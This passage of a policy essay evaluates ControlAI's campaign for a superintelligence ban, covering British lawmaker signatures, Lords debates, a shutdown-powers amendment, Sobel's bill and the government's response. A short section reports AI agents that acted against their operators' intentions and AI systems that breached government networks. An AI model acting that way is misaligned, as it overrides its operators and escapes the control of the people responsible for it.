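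A race between governments would be worse. Amadori answers that a democracy spreads its decisions over many more people than a start-up does. This answer is strongest for public decisions such as passing a law, and weaker for military programmes, which a few officials can begin in secret. It also has little bearing on China. Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity, but this would not deter a government that expected to control the AI.

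A ban could also do harm if it failed or if governments enforced it too harshly. In 2023 Seth Herd, another LessWrong commenter, wrote that a failed attempt to shut everything down could make extinction more likely. He cited an argument that a pause would drive research underground and into countries with weaker safety rules, though he did not find it entirely convincing. He thought that a permanent ban would require governments to ban computers or monitor every one, which could entrench a repressive world regime. A reader of the Spectre essay shared this fear, and was unenthusiastic about giving governments so much control over hardware, software and private life, despite finding the case for extinction risk fairly solid and a ban probably the least bad option.

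After an attack that many opponents of AI celebrated and safety advocates condemned, Transformer suggested that the safety movement may have invited such violence by sounding the alarm before it had a coalition broad enough to turn anger into political action. ControlAI does give frightened people something lawful to do, such as contacting their representatives, but it deliberately avoids building a coalition around every grievance against AI.

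### Amodei's gradual controls

In 2023 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called a moratorium the most extreme version of an extreme position. On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, about AI that improves itself. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) treated it as a renewed call for a pause. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development, loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties. All the leading companies would have to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, doubted that Anthropic genuinely wanted to slow down.

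Miotti and Alfour doubted it too. The following week, in ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, they pointed out that Anthropic had said only that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing. They accused Anthropic and OpenAI of using vague language to reassure people who fear AI while promising investors speed. When CNN asked Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark whether the company wanted the industry to slow down, he began by saying that Anthropic would keep building. Miotti and Alfour predicted that Amodei might attack supporters of a pause less often, but that the companies would change little in practice.

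In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, one reader complained that ControlAI had cut Clark's answers short. Clark had gone on to mention loss of control and taking a foot off the accelerator, and Anthropic had promised to organise discussions about coordination and publish the results. Another reader thought the option to pause was a clear and reasonable goal. People who expect AI to go well if developers take precautions want to be able to pause, but would consider it a terrible waste to do so now. ControlAI was right that Anthropic had not called for a pause, but its stronger claim that the company was being deliberately deceptive needs more evidence than a few lines from an interview.

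A few hours after Miotti and Alfour published their criticism, Amodei published another essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that the risks had become clear enough to justify going beyond transparency rules to binding regulation. He proposed regulating the most powerful models as aviation authorities regulate aircraft, with compulsory testing and audits and a power to block or reverse a release. Amadori replied in *Alex Amadori's Shortform* that governments would have to restrict the development of powerful AI globally, because a model can be dangerous while its developer is still using it internally, before controls on its release take effect. Amodei also wanted a coalition of democracies to take the lead in AI. Amadori thought its members would still cut corners to win the race, and that a losing country would still have a reason to attack first.

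Amadori's *The Three Filters*, published the same day, argues that nearly every plan for superintelligence ends in war, extinction or permanent dictatorship. He describes these as his personal views, which mostly overlap with ControlAI's.

Amodei's plan is also relevant to Alfour's case against evaluations, because compulsory testing would make evaluators less dependent on the companies' goodwill, and a regulator with the power to block a release could act on their findings. But the tests would govern only a model's release, whereas ControlAI would make a company prove its case before running the model at all. The usefulness of the tests would also depend heavily on what evaluators could establish. The UK's AI Security Institute says its evaluations are not comprehensive and it does not aim to designate any system as safe.

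## Whether briefing lawmakers has brought a ban closer

Britain can ban superintelligence only if a government accepts the idea and Parliament passes a law. Since late 2024 ControlAI has won over many backbenchers and peers, and some of them have taken its proposals to Parliament. The government refused to support the ban they asked for in September 2026, although the prime minister later adopted a weaker version of another of their requests.

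### The signatures

The number of lawmakers backing ControlAI's statement rose from 112 at the time of the Spectre essay in February to 125 by 5 May 2026, according to lgonza. Of the 125, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. By then, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. Its British email subscribers had sent over 10,000 messages, but lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to them, so ControlAI's staff probably won most of the others themselves.

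The LessWrong critic who found Ben Lake's speech was unimpressed by the total. Only about 35 of the 112 were MPs, out of 650 in the Commons. The critic picked five of them at random, searched for what they had said about AI, and apart from Lake's speech found either nothing or comments on deepfakes, sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok, and the effect of data centres on the climate. The critic also pointed out that 33 MPs had signed a February motion calling for restrictions on AI chatbots that might harm children. Many MPs seemed to dislike AI in general, so it was perhaps not very hard to get 35 of them to sign something against it.

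Alfour replied that he had only set out to show that a cluster of organisations had avoided talking about extinction. The critic was willing to believe that the experts who had warned ControlAI against raising the subject were wrong, but thought it was still unclear whether campaigning for a moratorium achieved more than winning support for the AI Security Institute and better evaluations.

The comparison with the chatbot motion is useful, but it only partly supports the critic. MPs hear from constituents about children and chatbots, whereas hardly anyone was writing to them about superintelligence in 2024, so getting as many MPs to sign a statement about extinction as signed the motion is a real achievement.

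The statement's request is more modest than its subject suggests. Its signatories ask the UK to deliver on "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour had made that promise by July 2024, before ControlAI approached anyone. A Labour MP who signed was therefore asking the party to keep its own promise, and a Conservative could sign to embarrass the government for not having kept it.

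### Comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns that had sought public support, mostly from parliamentarians. They chose the eight for variety and collected figures on how many people each recruited, how quickly, with how many staff, and with what advantages at the start. ControlAI recruited 125 lawmakers in 16 months with roughly three advisers working on Parliament. That is about 94 a year, or 31 per adviser. They concluded that ControlAI was at or near the top of the group for speed.

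ControlAI's lead looks smaller when only MPs are counted. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won the support of 192 MPs in about five and a half years, or about 35 a year. ControlAI had about 46 MPs after 16 months, which is roughly the same rate. The People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in its first 12 months. Zero Hour also had only one or two people working on Parliament, so it may have recruited as many parliamentarians per person each year as ControlAI did.

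But both of those campaigns started with much more support. Parliament had passed a climate law and adopted a net zero target before Zero Hour began. The People's Pledge had a sympathetic press and polls showing that 61% of the public wanted a referendum, and Boris Johnson signed it within ten days. ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts and a subject that few MPs had heard of. It still kept pace with Zero Hour, which is impressive, even if a new campaign may find its first supporters more easily than its later ones.

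The authors rate ControlAI's request as "high" commitment, the same as Zero Hour's. Their example of high commitment is publicly backing specific legislation at some risk to one's career. ControlAI's statement named no bill and asked for something the governing party had promised, so "moderate" would be a fairer rating. The mention of extinction might expose signatories to ridicule, but it doesn't commit them to voting a particular way.

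Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which demanded the world's first binding national climate law, is the most relevant of the eight to the prospects of a ban. It began in May 2005, the government announced a climate bill 18 months later, and the bill became law in 2008. By then 412 MPs had signed a motion in support. But Friends of the Earth had well over a hundred staff, an alliance of more than 100 organisations and around 200,000 people writing to their MPs. ControlAI has about 50,000 British email subscribers and avoids broad alliances on principle. The Big Ask suggests that a novel law can follow quickly from a parliamentary campaign, but it had far more public pressure behind it than ControlAI had in its first 16 months.

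lgonza's comparison has other limits. All eight campaigns were well known and relatively successful, which makes them a demanding standard but leaves out campaigns that collected signatures quickly and then achieved nothing. None of them worked on AI safety, so the comparison can't show whether a donor would do more good by funding ControlAI or an evaluation organisation. The authors nevertheless conclude that ControlAI is among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. They disclose that some ControlAI staff founded their group, Torchbearer Community, and that ControlAI commented on a draft. They also acknowledge that it remains to be seen whether parliamentary support will lead to legislation.

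One reason to doubt that briefing lawmakers has brought a ban closer is that ControlAI spent most of its time with people who don't decide which bills the government will back. Ministers make that decision, and between late 2024 and the end of 2025 they held at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI.

### Two debates in the Lords

ControlAI's influence is easiest to see in the House of Lords. On 8 January 2026 Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a debate with a speech he had prepared with ControlAI's help, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). He asked the government to recognise superintelligence publicly as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and champion an international prohibition. He also said that Amodei had put the chance of AI "destroying humanity" at 10 to 25%, repeating an overstatement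 ControlAI made in 2023. Fairfax was already concerned about such dangers, having first spoken about them in the Lords in his twenties and returned to the subject two years before this debate.

Most of the other speakers wanted more regulation, but only Lord Goldsmith explicitly joined Fairfax in asking for a ban. Baroness Kidron was more worried about Britain's dependence on American technology companies, and Baroness Bennett suspected that much of the talk about human-level AI was hype.

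Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, raised the ban itself, asking what plans the government had for an international moratorium on superintelligence. He too thanked ControlAI for its support. In Parallel Parliament's transcript, ten members spoke before the minister and were about evenly divided. Lord Strasburger called a moratorium and binding international regulation "our only hope", and the Bishop of Hereford and Baroness Foster also wanted a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones thought one highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because Donald Trump's administration would probably obstruct it. Lord Tarassenko, who had consulted colleagues at the AI Security Institute, thought a moratorium unenforceable. He preferred an ethics commission, and asked the government to consult on regulating general AI, including the pros and cons of legally requiring companies to open their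 models to testing.

Lord Markham accepted that serious people put the risk at around 10%, but he was more afraid of a one-sided moratorium than of Western companies carrying on. He pointed out that North Korea acquired nuclear weapons even though they need enriched uranium and huge facilities that other countries can observe. He thought superintelligence would be easier to hide, and that whoever built it first would probably take everything. Hunt had asked for an international agreement, so Markham was partly attacking a different proposal. Still, he believed much of the warning and drew the conclusion that critics of ControlAI fear.

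This debate complicates Alfour's claim that persuasion is the easiest step. Several of the doubters knew about superintelligence and cared about the danger, but they doubted that a ban would work. Neither the Center for AI Safety's statement nor a briefing on extinction addresses that doubt.

### From a kill switch to a ban

In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP and ControlAI supporter, drafted an amendment to a government cyber security bill with ControlAI's input. Eleven MPs from several parties co-sponsored the amendment, NC12, titled *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models*. It would let ministers obtain powers to shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. They would have to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligent AI. lgonza describes NC12 as the first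 proposed British legislation to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national security.

NC12 would not have stopped anyone from building superintelligence. It would have let ministers act only after an AI had helped to compromise an important computer network, and only if that AI was already available to many people in the UK or to essential services. A model that a company was still testing privately might not have qualified, although ControlAI considers that stage especially dangerous. MPs discussed the bill on 16 June, and Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists NC12 among many amendments grouped for debate. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* shows that an amendment requiring a strategy for digital sovereignty, which the Liberal Democrats had urged MPs to support,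 lost by 255 votes to 77 that day, which suggests that NC12 would have had little chance in a vote.

ControlAI drafted a bill to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence, and Sobel introduced it on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Such bills usually have little chance of passing without the government's support, and MPs often propose them to raise awareness, according to MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026), which appeared the day before.

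Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They asked him to support Sobel's bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

This letter is much better evidence than the original statement because it named a bill that would ban superintelligence, and the Labour MPs who signed it were pressing their own prime minister to back that bill. If all of the signatories came from the 93 at Westminster who had signed the statement by May, about three-quarters of that group were prepared to go further. The proportion is lower if some were new supporters. Dozens of British lawmakers have now publicly supported a ban, which the 112 signatures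 in Alfour's essay did not show.

### The government's response

The government told reporters that Sobel's bill was not the right approach. On 28 September it also answered a written question from Lord Goldsmith about international rules for superintelligence. Its reply, in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". Ministers had used almost the same words in both Lords debates in January, when Lord Clement-Jones objected that nobody can regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator. The policy stayed the same despite a change of government between those debates and the September reply, although Sobel welcomed the new government's decision to give AI a place at the Cabinet table.

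The promised regulation of the most powerful systems did not appear either. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that when peers asked about AI legislation in July, a minister pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill". So ControlAI's most modest request had 125 supporters but had not become law.

Parliament had set the second reading of Sobel's bill for 13 November. On 19 November, Ben Lake led what Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described as the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. Lake planned to ask for binding rules and for Britain to lead international talks through the G20. The critic on LessWrong had doubted that any MP ranked AI takeover among their top five issues, but by November Lake and Sobel were at least plausible counterexamples.

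On 30 November Burnham went further than any of his ministers had. He warned that AI could develop faster than humans can control it, PoliticsHome reported in *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026). The Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that he wanted countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and would use the G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

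The letter had asked Burnham for a ban at home and for international action. He proposed an international compact on keeping AI under human control, but it did not prohibit building superintelligence. He did not adopt the domestic ban, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that he wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. Countries that took the principle of human control seriously might eventually conclude that they had to forbid superintelligence, but they could also sign the compact and let their companies continue developing it.

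It is difficult to say how much ControlAI contributed to this. It had briefed the prime minister's office by May, under Burnham's predecessor, and its supporters had asked for the G20 initiative. But when the Labour MP Liam Byrne questioned Burnham that day, Burnham quoted a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute. According to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the institute warned that companies are using AI to build their next models and that this appears to be speeding up development. Byrne thought Burnham had taken many of his principles from a parliamentary report on AI safety published a fortnight earlier. Burnham's evidence came from a government institute, although Alfour counts such institutes among the respectable alternatives to plain speaking.

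### Canada and the United States

ControlAI has used the same method abroad with fewer people. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. lgonza says these meetings led to several hearings on the risks of superintelligence. ControlAI has also started a Canadian campaign that asks directly for a prohibition. If many Canadian lawmakers sign up, that will be better evidence of support for a ban than the British statement, because they will have explicitly backed one.

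In the US, also over about nine months, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff had by May briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as staff in more than 90 congressional offices. That is a small part of Congress, which has 535 voting members, and lgonza lists no American results comparable to the Canadian hearings.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a U.S. bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for offenders. Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* links the bill to fears about AI agents and compares its penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill also covers "precursor" traits, a term ControlAI uses too. But the shared term isn't enough evidence to credit ControlAI with the bill, since other campaigners could have supplied the idea.

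### The alarm of September 2026

The two bills appeared in the same month, after a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly acted against their operators' intentions. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Kanishka Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told Parliament on 7 September about incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had reported. Agents left alone with a task for hours or days had taken consequential actions that nobody expected. Sobel introduced his bill the next day. The same month, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction, and the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* described a surge of public attention.

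These events cannot explain ControlAI's earlier achievements, because it had its 125 signatures, both Lords debates and NC12 before the summer began. They probably explain part of what followed. When Lake argued for regulation in November, he cited AI systems that had breached government networks and a warning from an engineer who had recently left Anthropic. The same news very likely helped to gather 70 signatures for the September letter.

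The American bill suggests that alarm can lead lawmakers to propose a ban even where ControlAI has barely started. In Britain, ControlAI's preparation seems to have made a more specific difference, since it had a draft law ready, an MP who had already worked with it on NC12, and a group of lawmakers who knew the arguments. Sobel might have introduced the same bill without the incidents, but to less interest. MPs would probably still have demanded action on AI agents if ControlAI had not been involved, but they might have asked for better testing or security rather than a ban on superintelligence.

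### A 10% chance for $50 million a year

Miotti, Alfour and Amadori estimated that their campaign would have about a 10% chance of achieving a ban with $50 million a year, and about a 30% chance with $500 million a year. The title of their plan, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, sounds more confident than these estimates.

The British campaign is some help with the early part of such a forecast, because it shows roughly how many lawmakers a handful of advisers can meet and how many will sign. More money would presumably pay for more advisers. The later steps are much harder to estimate. ControlAI has not yet seen a government adopt a ban as policy, so there is no way to work out how many signatures, debates or letters that takes. An international ban would also need the cooperation of the US, where ControlAI's work is at an early stage, and either China's agreement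 or enough power to deter it.

Someone who thinks superintelligence is likely to kill everyone might consider $50 million a year cheap for a 10% chance of preventing it, or even a 1% chance. But that doesn't tell a donor whether to fund ControlAI or technical research, because research could also be worth the money at very low odds. The outcome will also reveal little about the forecast's accuracy, because even if the 10% estimate is right, a campaign with $50 million a year will fail nine times out of ten.
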